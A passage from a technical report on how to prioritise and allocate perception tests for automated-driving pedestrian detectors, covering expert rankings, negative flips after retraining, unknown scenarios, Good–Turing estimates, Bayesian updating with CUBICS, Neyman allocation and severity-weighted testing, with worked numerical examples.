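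In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that were unlikely to appear in models' training data, and tested 19 people in a laboratory and a large collection of models on them. The best person and the best model did about equally well on three distortions, including one that broke the picture into coloured tiles. The best model did far better on the other three, which covered the object with geometric shapes or stickers, or altered the brightness in a chequerboard pattern. An expert who judged by human performance would have overestimated how hard these three were for the best models. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, and Li and colleagues conclude that better performance has not made models more human-like.

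Models can also fail on pictures that people find easy. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used 10,000 small pictures, each labelled by about 50 people, and measured human difficulty by how much those people disagreed. Some pictures that people found easy, and that resembled many training pictures, were still difficult for the network. The causes included cluttered backgrounds and text in the picture.

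Another model may be a better guide than a person to which conditions to test first. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), people and convolutional networks estimated values from bar charts, and the networks' errors agreed more closely with one another than with people's. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measured how consistently different models represent the same image. This consistency was more closely related to how difficult the image was for models than to human measures, such as how easily people recognise or name what it shows. Both results fit Wan and Wang's finding that other models' failures were a good guide to which combinations to test.

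None of these image experiments involved detecting pedestrians from a moving car, and many of the distortions never occur on a road. For driving, there is evidence that conditions that are hard for people are also hard for models. In a simulation described in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), heavy cloud, moderate rain and fog, a low sun and a partly hidden stop sign together delayed detection too long for the car to react safely. Most engineers would have expected this, but the simulation varied conditions they already suspected, so it was more likely to confirm their expectations than to reveal an unexpected problem like the reflective strips.

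### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

An expert's first choice can be compared with data only if someone recorded it, and developers don't always do so. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who worked on automated driving. Seven came from suppliers of parts and systems, four from carmakers, one from a research company and one from the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of the interviewees then reviewed the findings in a focus group.

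Interviewees reported that teams often don't document their assumptions about operating conditions as assumptions, so a developer who later reads the specification can't tell which statements somebody has checked. For example, if an engineer assumes that spray from lorries never reaches the sensor and writes the specification accordingly, the test team has no reason to test for spray.

Vague wording causes a similar problem. One of the study's examples is "good weather conditions", which has no agreed meaning. If one engineer includes drizzle and another does not, their predictions cannot be compared with the same test results.

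The people who develop the driving functions often had little part in defining the operating conditions (the ODD), although they know the most about the technology's limits. One interviewee started with the intended uses and derived the ODD from them, while another started with an ODD and looked for uses that fitted it. An expert's belief about what the system can handle may enter late in the first approach, whereas it shapes the later choices in the second.

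Heyn and colleagues also point out that developers often restrict a model's operating conditions implicitly by choosing its training and validation data. The data then partly reflect the experts' judgement. In the lidar study, the decision to record mostly on motorways left too few urban scenes to test the experts' idea about road context. Developers who believe that cities matter little could go on believing it for years, because they would not collect the evidence against it.

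The interviews describe what practitioners experience, but they don't measure how often undocumented assumptions cause failures. Most of the supplier interviews came from a single company, and practices may have changed since 2022. Documenting assumptions takes little effort in any case. A team can keep a dated list of each assumption, who made it, why they made it and what test would show it to be wrong.

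### A study that would settle the question

A limited search found no study that recorded experts' rankings of conditions before a perception test and then compared them with the results. The validation of CV-HAZOP came close, but it checked whether hazards chosen by experts were harder than random image areas, not whether the experts could rank the hazards.

Researchers could run such a study with existing methods. They could choose 20 situations and ask a dozen engineers from different specialities for low, middle and high estimates of a new detector's miss rate in each. The engineers must not have seen the detector's results. The researchers would seal the estimates, run the tests, and compare the predicted ranking of the situations with the measured one.

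The tests have to be large enough to rank the situations correctly. If the real miss rates in two situations are 4 and 6 per cent, a test with 300 pedestrians in each would put them in the wrong order about one time in eight. With 1,000 pedestrians in each, this would happen about one time in fifty, but testing all 20 situations would then require 20,000 pedestrians. Researchers could save effort by treating situations with similar results as tied.

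A practical way to score the experts is to count how many of the five worst situations they placed in their top five. A panel guessing at random would score 1.25 on average, at least three about 7 per cent of the time, and at least four about once in 200 attempts. A score of four would therefore be strong evidence of skill.

Beating random guesses is a low standard, though, because a team has other ways to set its first priorities. The researchers should compare the experts' ranking with three separate rankings, based on the previous detector's miss rates, incident records, and ordinary drivers' ratings of how well they can see in each situation. If the experts did no better than the drivers, their specialist knowledge would add little. The same data would show how many true miss rates fell within the experts' ranges and how strongly the experts' errors were correlated.

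Two additions would cover the remaining risks. Half of a larger panel could read a report of a recent smoke incident before answering, and the difference between the halves' answers would measure how much vivid failures influence experts' choices. To find conditions missing from the list, researchers could take a random sample of the detector's misses from ordinary driving, have people describe each scene in their own words, and count how many involved a condition that no expert had named.

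A single company could make this comparison on a small scale, with little extra work, by asking its engineers to predict a new detector's weak situations before each round of tests it already plans. If the previous detector's results predicted those situations better than the engineers did, the company could use those results to rank familiar conditions and save the engineers' time for conditions in which no detector had yet been tested.

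## Do old priorities hold for new models and unlisted conditions?

A previous detector's results help rank conditions only if the new detector has similar weaknesses. Retraining, a different sensor or a move to another city can change those weaknesses. Old results also can't help rank a condition that nobody has listed.

### New errors in a better model

Suppose a team retrains the invented detector from the first section and runs both versions on the same 1,000 pedestrians. The old version misses 40 and the new one misses 29. The new version finds 20 pedestrians that the old one misses, but it misses 9 that the old one finds. Researchers call each of those 9 misses a negative flip. The negative flip rate is 9 ÷ 1,000, or 0.9 per cent.

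Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured this rate for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Two ResNet-152 networks trained from different random starting points both had 78.3 per cent accuracy but differed on 10.4 per cent of the pictures. If gains and losses are equal, replacing one with the other adds new errors on 5.2 per cent of pictures without improving overall accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 added new errors on 3 per cent.

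ResNet-152 misclassifies 21.7 per cent of the pictures, and the same figures imply that about three quarters of these errors are on pictures that its twin also got wrong. For the upgrade from AlexNet, the share is 86 per cent. Some of these pictures may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so that any model would misclassify them. Old failures are a good source of test cases for a new classifier, but between one in seven and one in four of its errors are on pictures that its predecessor classified correctly.

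More recent work also finds new errors in object detectors. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compared two detectors object by object on COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The detector with the better overall scores missed some objects that the weaker one found.

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) tested how such changes affect braking. They ran one detector at low and high image resolution on 850 recorded driving scenes and passed both results to a simple braking controller. Higher resolution changed the score of the braking decision in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and made it worse in 46.9 per cent of those, or about 4 per cent of all frames. When they replaced the detector with a different one, three clear upgrades still worsened the braking decision in 40.7 to 44.2 per cent of the frames where they affected it.

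These percentages include braking for ghost objects, so they are not miss rates. Single frames may also be a poor guide to whole drives. In 70 simulated continuations where the change affected safety, the direction of the effect matched the single-frame score in only 57 per cent.

New errors matter for a priority list when they cluster in particular conditions. The two versions of the invented detector might compare like this:

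| Situation | Pedestrians | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 700 | 14 | 7 |
| Day, rain | 180 | 9 | 5 |
| Night, dry | 100 | 7 | 9 |
| Night, rain | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 29 |

Dry nights move from last place to first when the situations are ranked by number of misses, although the overall miss rate has fallen from 4 to 2.9 per cent. The rise from 7 to 9 could easily be chance, so the team should test more pedestrians before acting on it. If the same nine new errors had been spread evenly over the four situations, dry nights would have stayed near the bottom, so a negative flip rate can't show whether a ranking still holds.

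### Changes of task, sensor and place

Training a detector for a narrower task can create large new weaknesses. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports that after the detector OWLv2 was trained further on a restricted list of object types, its average precision on types outside that list fell from 55.64 to 7.17. The share of these objects that it marked with a box fell much less, from 97.96 to 78.00 per cent, so it often located an object but named it wrongly. A vehicle can steer around an obstacle without identifying it, but it may predict the obstacle's path badly, as Uber's car did in Tempe. A list of test priorities drawn up for the earlier version would have placed these object types near the bottom.

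According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips in classification (errors on inputs the old model classified correctly) are most likely when developers add new classes. A team that teaches its model to recognise e-scooters should therefore retest it on pedestrians and cyclists, even if the old model recognised them well.

A change of sensor is harder to check than retraining. Hoss and colleagues point out that a recording fixes the sensor hardware and its position on the car, but testers can run any number of perception algorithms on it. A team can therefore test a retrained model on all its old recordings, but it cannot use them to test a new camera, because nobody knows what that camera would have recorded. Some conditions on the list may also no longer apply. For example, moving a camera from behind the windscreen to the roof makes a dirty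 windscreen irrelevant, but exposes the lens to rain that the wipers used to clear.

Abrecht and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that keep the same sensor types and the same way of combining them. Published measurements of how well a ranking of conditions holds when the sensors change are hard to find.

One indirect result concerns a change of city. Cong and Luong trained models to predict which frames would gain most from higher resolution, in effect ranking frames by priority. On drives not included in the training, one model reduced the braking loss by 7 percentage points more than random selection did. When they trained the models in one city and tested them in the other, none beat random selection. Training in only one city also left less training data, which may explain part of the failure. The result concerns computing effort for single frames, so it is a reason to check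 a priority list in a new city but weak evidence that the list will be wrong.

Priorities can change in a new city even if every miss rate stays the same. For example, rainy nights might account for 8 per cent of pedestrians there instead of 2 per cent. For every 1,000 pedestrians overall, a detector that misses half of those on rainy nights would then miss 40 of them instead of 10, which is more than it would miss in all other situations combined.

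Test priorities also depend on the software that uses the perception output. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies driving systems in which an update to the perception model can disrupt later modules trained on the old model's output. Tests of perception alone would not reveal this disruption. The paper compares retraining those modules, fine-tuning them, and "stitching", which leaves them unchanged and inserts a small conversion layer. Hoss and colleagues note that if testers weight perception errors by the danger they cause in simulated drives, they must recalculate the weights after even a minor update to the driving software.

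### Old failures as regression tests

A regression test checks that a new version can still do something an earlier version could, or that a repaired fault has stayed repaired. Past malfunctions are worth keeping as regression tests because repairs can fail, as Waymo's did, and rerunning a recording takes few resources.

However, a test set of only old failures cannot reveal negative flips, because these occur on inputs that the old model handled correctly. The team therefore also needs a sample of old successes. If the new version misses 1 per cent of the pedestrians that the old one found, a random sample of 300 of those pedestrians has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one flip. Sampling each condition separately would show which conditions have the highest flip rates.

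Old failures also become less informative as developers reuse them in tests. Hoss and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate a model on the same test set several times may unintentionally optimise the model for that set. If the failed images have entered the training data, a pass may show only that the network has memorised them. Fresh examples of the same failure, such as smoke on a different street, make a better test.

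Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on pictures that the old one classified correctly. For a small network trained twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent.

In that experiment, 92 per cent of the new model's errors were on pictures that the old model also got wrong, compared with 79 per cent without the method. This makes old failures a better guide to the new model, but mainly because the new model has kept more of the old weaknesses. Combining several networks both before and after the update lowered the flip rate further, to 1.70 per cent, and reduced overall errors, but each combination had about 15 times as many parameters as a single network.

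### Conditions on nobody's list

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, found a weakness that few lists would include in a detector that combines lidar data from two viewpoints. They edited real recordings, removing lidar points outside the labelled objects, in a pattern taken from bad weather, and keeping every point on the vehicles.

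The detector lost 72 of its 326 correct detections (22.1 per cent) and gained 18. It lost only 10 to 18 when the researchers removed the same number of surrounding points at random. When they restored the network's internal features around the objects to their earlier values, 71 of the 72 lost detections returned. The detector had therefore depended on a vehicle's surroundings as well as the vehicle itself. A tester whose list contained only "rain" might have recorded the failures but attributed them to poor lidar returns from the vehicles.

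An overall score could have hidden the problem. On one public recording, a different detector lost 23 correct detections and gained 28, so the total went up. On the public recordings, the bad-weather pattern was not always worse than random removal, which suggests the effect varies between detectors and places.

ISO 21448 has a place for such cases. It divides scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

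| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian in dry daylight, whom tests show the system detects | Heavy smoke, after the Zoox incident |
| **Unknown** | An odd vehicle that nobody has considered but the system handles | A weakness that no test or incident has yet revealed |

Engineers can repair a known hazardous scenario or exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD), but they have to find an unknown one first. A priority list can rank only known scenarios. For the railway perception network tested on images without a fog label, fog was an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody added it to the images.

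According to Abrecht and colleagues, Clause 11 of the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring in the field, both to check the estimate of that risk and to find new risks as the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give e-scooters as an example of such a change. Many data sets contain no e-scooters, so a network would generally classify an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, although the rider moves much faster.

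A scenario's place in the table also depends on the model. After retraining, a pedestrian in dry daylight is still a known scenario, but engineers have to confirm that it is still not hazardous.

### The Good–Turing estimate

A record of malfunctions can give some idea of how much is missing from the list. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the formula:

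chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ items seen.

Suppose engineers have traced 200 malfunctions to conditions, and 14 of these conditions appear only once in the record. The chance that the next malfunction comes from a condition not yet in the record is then about 14 ÷ 200, or 7 per cent. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes as the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

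We can see why the formula works by removing each malfunction from the record in turn and checking whether its condition appears among the other 199. For 14 of the 200 it does not, so each of those 14 would have involved a condition not yet in the record if it had come last.

The formula can also estimate how often conditions seen only once will recur. If nine conditions appear exactly twice, the chance that the next malfunction has a condition seen only once is about 2 × 9 ÷ 200, or 9 per cent. Together with the 7 per cent for unseen conditions, this means about one malfunction in six would involve a condition for which the team has at most one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for machine-learning systems by setting a minimum number of examples for each condition. With these counts, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 12 per cent for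 the 7 per cent estimate.

The estimate assumes that malfunctions are independent draws from the same system in similar operation. If one foggy morning produced 30 of the 200 malfunctions, the team should count them as one event, because counting them separately inflates the total and makes the list look more complete. Engineers also have to assign causes correctly. If they had filed ten of the 14 unusual cases under "poor visibility", only four single cases would remain and the estimate would fall to 2 per cent, even though the detector had not changed.

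After retraining, the assumption of a single system no longer holds. Suppose three common conditions caused 150 of the 200 malfunctions and retraining eliminates all three weaknesses. The same amount of driving would then produce about 50 malfunctions, about 14 of them with new conditions. The chance that the next malfunction has a new condition rises to 28 per cent, even though the system is safer. This also assumes that retraining created no new weaknesses, and the old record can't contain evidence of those. The team therefore has to collect malfunctions from the new model, and can start by running it on old labelled recordings.

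The estimate covers only how often new conditions will appear. They could cause mild braking or a death.

### Have enough kinds of scenario been seen?

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) asked how much driving data is enough to contain every kind of scenario. They took 9,841 training scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each scenario showed the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. A neural network sorted the scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories.

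They then applied the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws a collector needs to get every type of coupon. To represent an undiscovered category, they added an imaginary one with a chosen probability. The table shows how many scenarios gave a 95 per cent chance of seeing every category, including the imaginary one:

| Known categories | Imaginary category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
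|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The right-hand column uses the same calculation as the 300 pedestrians in the first section, in which something with probability p takes about 3 ÷ p draws to appear at least once. Rare known categories probably determine the result in the left-hand column. For example, a category with only one of the 9,841 scenarios would need about 29,500 draws.

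This may also resolve a disagreement. Roßberg and colleagues report that Hauer and colleagues, in an earlier study using artificial data, needed almost the same number of scenarios for 15 categories (2,991) as for 45 (3,001), and concluded that the number of categories did not matter. The number does matter if finer sorting creates categories rarer than the imaginary category.

By this measure, the training data were sufficient in only one of the nine cases, the one with 64 categories and an imaginary category of 1 in 1,000. A team could make its data look complete by using broader categories. Roßberg and colleagues recognise this problem and say there is still no reliable way to choose the number of categories. They also call their figures approximate, because they ran 100,000 simulations and the planned precision would have required up to trillions.

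The frequencies are also doubtful, because the researchers balanced the data between keeping lane, changing left and changing right, whereas real drivers mostly keep their lane. The network assigns every scenario to its nearest existing category, so a new kind of scenario could go unnoticed. The calculation also allows for only one undiscovered category. If there were 20, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 scenarios would have a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one.

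Roßberg and colleagues summarise an approach by De Gelder and colleagues that describes scenarios with tags and estimates how well the data cover the ODD. Experts must choose the tags, and the approach cannot detect a scenario that no tag describes. The highD categories have a similar gap for perception because they record how vehicles move but omit weather and light.

### Evidence for reusing a list

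There seems to be no accepted threshold for when a list of priorities is good enough for a new model. When a team retrains a model for the same sensors and city, it can run the old and new versions on the same labelled recordings and measure how much their errors overlap.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, offer two measures designed for vehicles that run several detectors at once, but they can also be used to compare an old version with a new one. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. The original measures average over images and also count ghost objects. If only misses are counted in the invented example, coverage is 98 per cent, because both versions missed the same 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians. Certainty is 95.1 per cent, because 49 pedestrians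 were missed by at least one version. Independent errors would have produced only about one shared miss, so the two versions share weaknesses.

The team also has to compare the versions condition by condition. Suppose that, of 300 pedestrians in fog, the new version misses 12 that the old one found and finds 3 that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good in fog, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 28 comparisons. Because a search over many slices can turn up such a split by chance, the team should confirm it on new recordings before changing the list.

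A new sensor requires new recordings. Mounting the old and new cameras on one car gives matched images of the same streets in the same fog. For a new city, the team needs to know how often each condition occurs there. It also needs enough images of local pedestrians to measure the miss rate in the conditions near the top of the old list and in a few near the bottom. If some of those near the bottom turn out to be among the worst, the team can't safely reuse the old order.

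The team can also check the old list against the new model's own malfunctions, by taking the first 60 from ordinary driving and counting how many involve listed conditions. If 57 do, the unlisted share is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 14 per cent. If only 40 do, the team should investigate the other 20 before using the old list to divide up its test budget.

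## How test results should change the priorities

Once a team begins testing a new model, it can judge each situation by both the ranking it started with and the results so far. It should still give the ranking considerable weight after ten tests, but very little after a thousand. Bayesian statistics lets the team make this change gradually by treating its initial belief as the result of a few imaginary tests and adding the real results as they arrive. CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, does this separately for every situation.

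### How CUBICS updates its estimates

CUBICS is mainly for field data. Developers can run a new detector in shadow mode, where it processes real sensor data but does not influence the vehicle. Each object it finds counts as a success and each miss as a failure.

For every situation, CUBICS stores an "opinion", a term from subjective logic, which is a calculus for reasoning with incomplete evidence. An opinion divides a total of 1 between belief that the detector works, disbelief and uncertainty. After s failures in n tests,

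disbelief = s ÷ (n + W) and uncertainty = W ÷ (n + W),

where W, the prior weight, is the number of imaginary tests. The base rate a is the share of those imaginary tests that fail, so the estimated failure rate is

(s + a · W) ÷ (n + W).

Suppose a detector has failed in 2 of 20 tests in rain at night and in 10 of 2,000 on clear days. With a prior weight of 2 and a base rate of 0.5, the team adds two imaginary tests to each situation, one of them a failure:

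| Situation | Measured rate | Estimated rate | Uncertainty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | 10% | 13.6% | 0.09 | 3% to 30% |
| Clear day | 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.001 | 0.3% to 0.9% |

The uncertainty depends only on the number of tests. To see which failure rates are still plausible, the team needs the interval from the probability distribution that corresponds to the opinion.

CUBICS then weights the situations by the operational profile. If rainy nights make up 2 per cent of use and clear days the other 98 per cent, the overall estimate is 0.02 × 13.6% + 0.98 × 0.55%, or 0.81 per cent, and rainy nights account for a third of it.

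A vehicle can't always identify its situation with certainty. If it gives rain a probability of 80 per cent and the detector misses a pedestrian, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one. This is simple, but it brings the estimated failure rates closer together than the true ones. Suppose the true rates are 50 per cent in rain and 7 per cent in dry weather, and both situations are equally common. If the vehicle always gives one situation a probability of 80 per cent and is right 80 per cent of the time, the estimates settle at about 36 per cent for rain and 21 per cent for dry weather, and more data doesn't correct them.

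### The tests of CUBICS

Herd and colleagues first simulated a detector with known failure rates in eight situations, which combined rain, wind and time of day. They started from almost complete uncertainty about the rates and ran 5,000 cycles. All eight estimates approached the true rates, though the distributions stayed wider for the rarer situations. The simulation always revealed the true situation, so it did not test the fractional updates.

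They then trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K and evaluated it on the collection's 10,000 validation images. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | People present | Found | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |
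| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |

Weighting the separate situations gave the same overall estimate as pooling them, 65.3 per cent, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The larger uncertainty is more realistic because it includes doubt about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model where performance is poor and uncertainty is low, and testing more where performance looks adequate but uncertainty is high. They place fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, which seems too generous. If each detection were independent, a detector that finds 65 per cent of people would find five or fewer out of 22 less than once in 10,000 trials, though several of the people may come from the same image. The team already has good reason to suspect a weakness there, and should collect foggy images to measure and repair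 it.

The base rate, or assumed share of failures, had little effect except where data were scarce. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 raised the estimated share found in fog from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent, but changed the clear-day figure by only 0.04 percentage points.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem. The group relabelled up to half of the clear-day results as foggy or snowy, and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences without creating false confidence. But their formula suggests that wrong labels can create false confidence about rare situations. If only 1 per cent of the people seen on clear days, about 42, were mislabelled as seen in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated share found in that fog would double to 51 per cent, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03. A team should therefore start by checking the labels of its rarest situations by hand.

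CUBICS has no procedure for choosing the dimensions. It uses the ones that BDD100K's labels provide, and acknowledges that the overall estimate does not account for conditions nobody has thought of. It also warns that a realistic number of dimensions would leave many situations with hardly any evidence, so the prior would largely determine the result. It suggests grouping situations into a hierarchy, so that estimates for situations with little evidence could use evidence from similar ones.

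### How long to trust the first ranking

A prior weight of 2 gives experts almost no influence, and Herd and colleagues note that it leaves out what the experts know. A team can give them more influence by raising the weight. Suppose the experts expected a failure rate of 5 per cent in rain at night, and the team considers their opinion worth 20 real tests. It sets the base rate to 0.05 and the prior weight to 20. After 2 failures in 20 tests, the estimate is 7.5 per cent, halfway between the experts' figure and the measured one. After 18 failures in 180 tests, it is 9.5 per cent, and the experts' share of the estimate falls to a tenth. A team that has recorded the experts' earlier predictions can set the prior weight according to how accurate they were.

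When test results flatly contradict the experts' estimate, the team should find out whether the experts misunderstood the question, the labels are wrong or the list lacks a dimension, rather than blend the two figures. If the true rate were 5 per cent, as the experts estimated, eight failures in 20 tests would occur about three times in a million. The formula would give 22.5 per cent, which neither the experts nor the results support.

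Results also go out of date. CUBICS counts all evidence equally, however old, and lists discounting old evidence as future work. A simple way to discount is to multiply the old counts by a factor between 0 and 1 after each retraining. With a factor of 0.1, the 2 failures in 20 tests become 0.2 in 2. The estimate for rain at night rises to 30 per cent and its uncertainty to 0.5, so the situation returns to the top of the test plan. If the sensors are unchanged, running the new model on the old recordings is better than guessing a factor.

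### Dividing the next 1,000 tests

Suppose the team can afford 1,000 more tests and wants the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate. The classical solution is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. As Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, explain, the number of tests in each situation should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For tests that either pass or fail, that is

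w · √(p · (1 − p)),

where w is the situation's share of use and p its failure rate. The values are 0.02 × 0.343 = 0.0069 for rain at night and 0.98 × 0.074 = 0.0724 for clear days. Rain at night therefore gets about 86 of the 1,000 tests, more than four times its share of use.

This calculation leaves out the 2,020 tests the team has already run. If the team will combine those with the 1,000 new tests, it should aim for the same proportions across all 3,020. That takes about 241 new tests in rain at night, because only 20 of the earlier tests covered that condition, far below its share.

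The formula needs the failure rates that the team is still trying to measure. If the first 20 tests in rain at night all passed, the measured rate would be zero, and the formula would assign no more tests to that situation. Morikawa and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly drawing a standard deviation for each situation from the values that are plausible given the results so far. The next test goes to the situation where, according to the drawn values, it would improve precision most. Draws for a barely tested situation vary widely, so it keeps getting tests. On a collection of online comments, the method's efficiency stayed within about 8 per cent of what perfect knowledge would have achieved. Its mean squared error was 7 to 14 per cent lower than with equal shares, while rules that relied on small first samples could do more than ten times worse. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable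 fallback for a team that distrusts its early estimates.

The team would need to allocate its tests differently to support a claim about a single situation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in rain at night is below 1 per cent, it needs 299 tests there without a failure. With 86 failure-free tests, it could claim only a rate below 3.4 per cent. The overall estimate needs fewer tests in rain at night because that situation has a weight of only 0.02. An error of 5 percentage points would make a claim about rainy nights worthless, but it would move the overall rate by only 0.1 point.

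A detector that has failed 2 of 20 tests has almost no chance of passing all of the next 299, so the team should repair it before running them. Even a detector with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, would pass all 299 tests only 22 per cent of the time.

If the team only wants to find failures to repair, it should run all 1,000 tests in rain at night, where it can expect about 136 failures, compared with five or six on clear days. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) reports that earlier studies, mostly of image classifiers, found that estimating accuracy and finding failures called for different selection methods. In the paper's own experiments with 17 models that classify program code, statistical sampling methods did not systematically sacrifice one aim for the other. The two aims therefore do not always conflict,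 but a team still has to decide which comes first.

### Where severity enters

So far every failure has counted the same. If the team wants to estimate expected harm instead of the failure rate, it multiplies each situation's weight by the harm that a failure does there. The table shows how this and the other aims change the plan:

| Aim | Rain at night | Clear days |
|---|---|---|
| Most precise overall failure rate | 86 | 914 |
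| Most precise overall harm, if a failure in rain at night does ten times as much | 486 | 514 |
| Show a failure rate below 1% in rain at night | 299, all passed | 701 left over |
| Find as many failures as possible | 1,000 | 0 |

When the team has to demonstrate that a failure rate is below a limit, the limit should be stricter for failures that do more harm. If failures in rain at night do ten times as much harm, the team might permit a rate of only 0.1 per cent, and demonstrating that rate takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

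The natural score for finding failures is the failure rate multiplied by the harm. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on a language-model agent that handles airline bookings. They gave each of 70 scenarios a fixed impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action), and replayed 824 recorded trials to compare ways of choosing which scenarios to run. Their method draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. It also uses information known in advance, such as whether a scenario involves a payment.

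With 50 trials, the method found failures with a total impact of 215, compared with 62 for equal shares. A much simpler rule, which multiplied the measured failure rate by the impact and chose at random 10 per cent of the time, reached 205. Most of the benefit therefore came from using failures and their impact to choose tests. The method's relative advantage over equal shares shrank as the budget grew, with totals of 1,054 and 858 at 700 trials. The score also counts repeated failures of the same scenario, although engineers learn little from another miss in rain at night after the first few dozen.

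*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) combines severity with a changing operational profile. Like the risk-based strategy of Schleiß and colleagues, its method assigns tests according to risk, but it recalculates the risk as vehicles send data on where and how they drive. The risk for each hazardous event, such as a burst tyre, in each class of driving conditions is the product of the probability of failure, the share of use, the likelihood of the event and its severity. After t tests without a failure, the method estimates the failure probability as 1 ÷ (2 + t), the same estimate that CUBICS gives with a prior weight of 2 and a base rate of 0.5.

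Suppose a repaired detector has passed 98 tests in rain at night and 898 on clear days. The estimated failure rates are 1 ÷ 100 and 1 ÷ 900, and the overall rate is 0.129 per cent. If the service moves to a city where rainy nights make up 8 per cent of use, the overall rate rises to 0.182 per cent. Another 200 tests in rain at night without a failure would bring it back to 0.129 per cent. Haensel and colleagues applied their method to the software that steers the vehicle, so applying it to perception is an extrapolation.

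Severity scores are guesses unless someone works out what happens when the system misses an object. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, simulated an automatic braking system and replaced its camera-based detector with a statistical model of the detector's errors. By concentrating the simulations on rare failures, they could estimate the probability of those failures with a practical number of runs. A team can use such a simulation to check whether misses in rain at night do more harm than misses by day.

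### The danger of testing only what looks suspicious

Sending tests to conditions with poor results or pessimistic forecasts can create a loop in which untested conditions stay untested. Suppose the experts expect a failure rate of 0.5 per cent in glare, and the team gives their opinion a large prior weight. Glare gets no tests, so its estimate stays at 0.5 per cent and it gets no tests in the next round. Meanwhile, the team tests in rain, and the failures it finds there seem to confirm that rain was the right priority. A search for weak slices can't break the loop, because it ranks only the data the team has collected.

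The remedy is to reserve part of every budget, perhaps 100 of 1,000 tests, for scenes that nobody chose for their difficulty. Some of these tests should use situations drawn from the list with equal probability, to expose any that the ranking placed too low. The others should use scenes drawn at random from ordinary driving, which can contain conditions missing from the list. Someone should describe each failure in these scenes in their own words before looking at the list of dimensions.

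A reserve of random tests finds unlisted conditions slowly. If such a condition affects 1 per cent of pedestrians and makes the detector miss half of those affected, 100 pedestrians from random scenes have a 39 per cent chance of including at least one such miss. With 500 pedestrians, collected over five rounds, the chance is 92 per cent. For much rarer conditions, the team still has to search deliberately. Perception testing has no established size for the reserve, and the 10 per cent share of random choices in the airline experiment was set beforehand. A team could enlarge its reserve whenever the random tests reveal failures that the ranking did not predict.

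The team can also use the random field scenes to check the overall estimate. Weighting by the operational profile gave 0.81 per cent, but weighting can't correct a biased choice of scenes within a situation, for instance if testers picked mostly pedestrians in dark clothes for the rainy nights. Suppose the detector fails on 10 of 500 pedestrians from random scenes. If the true failure rate were 0.81 per cent, ten or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 100 such samples, so the team should look for a missing dimension, biased scenes or wrong weights.

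### Modelling how often situations occur

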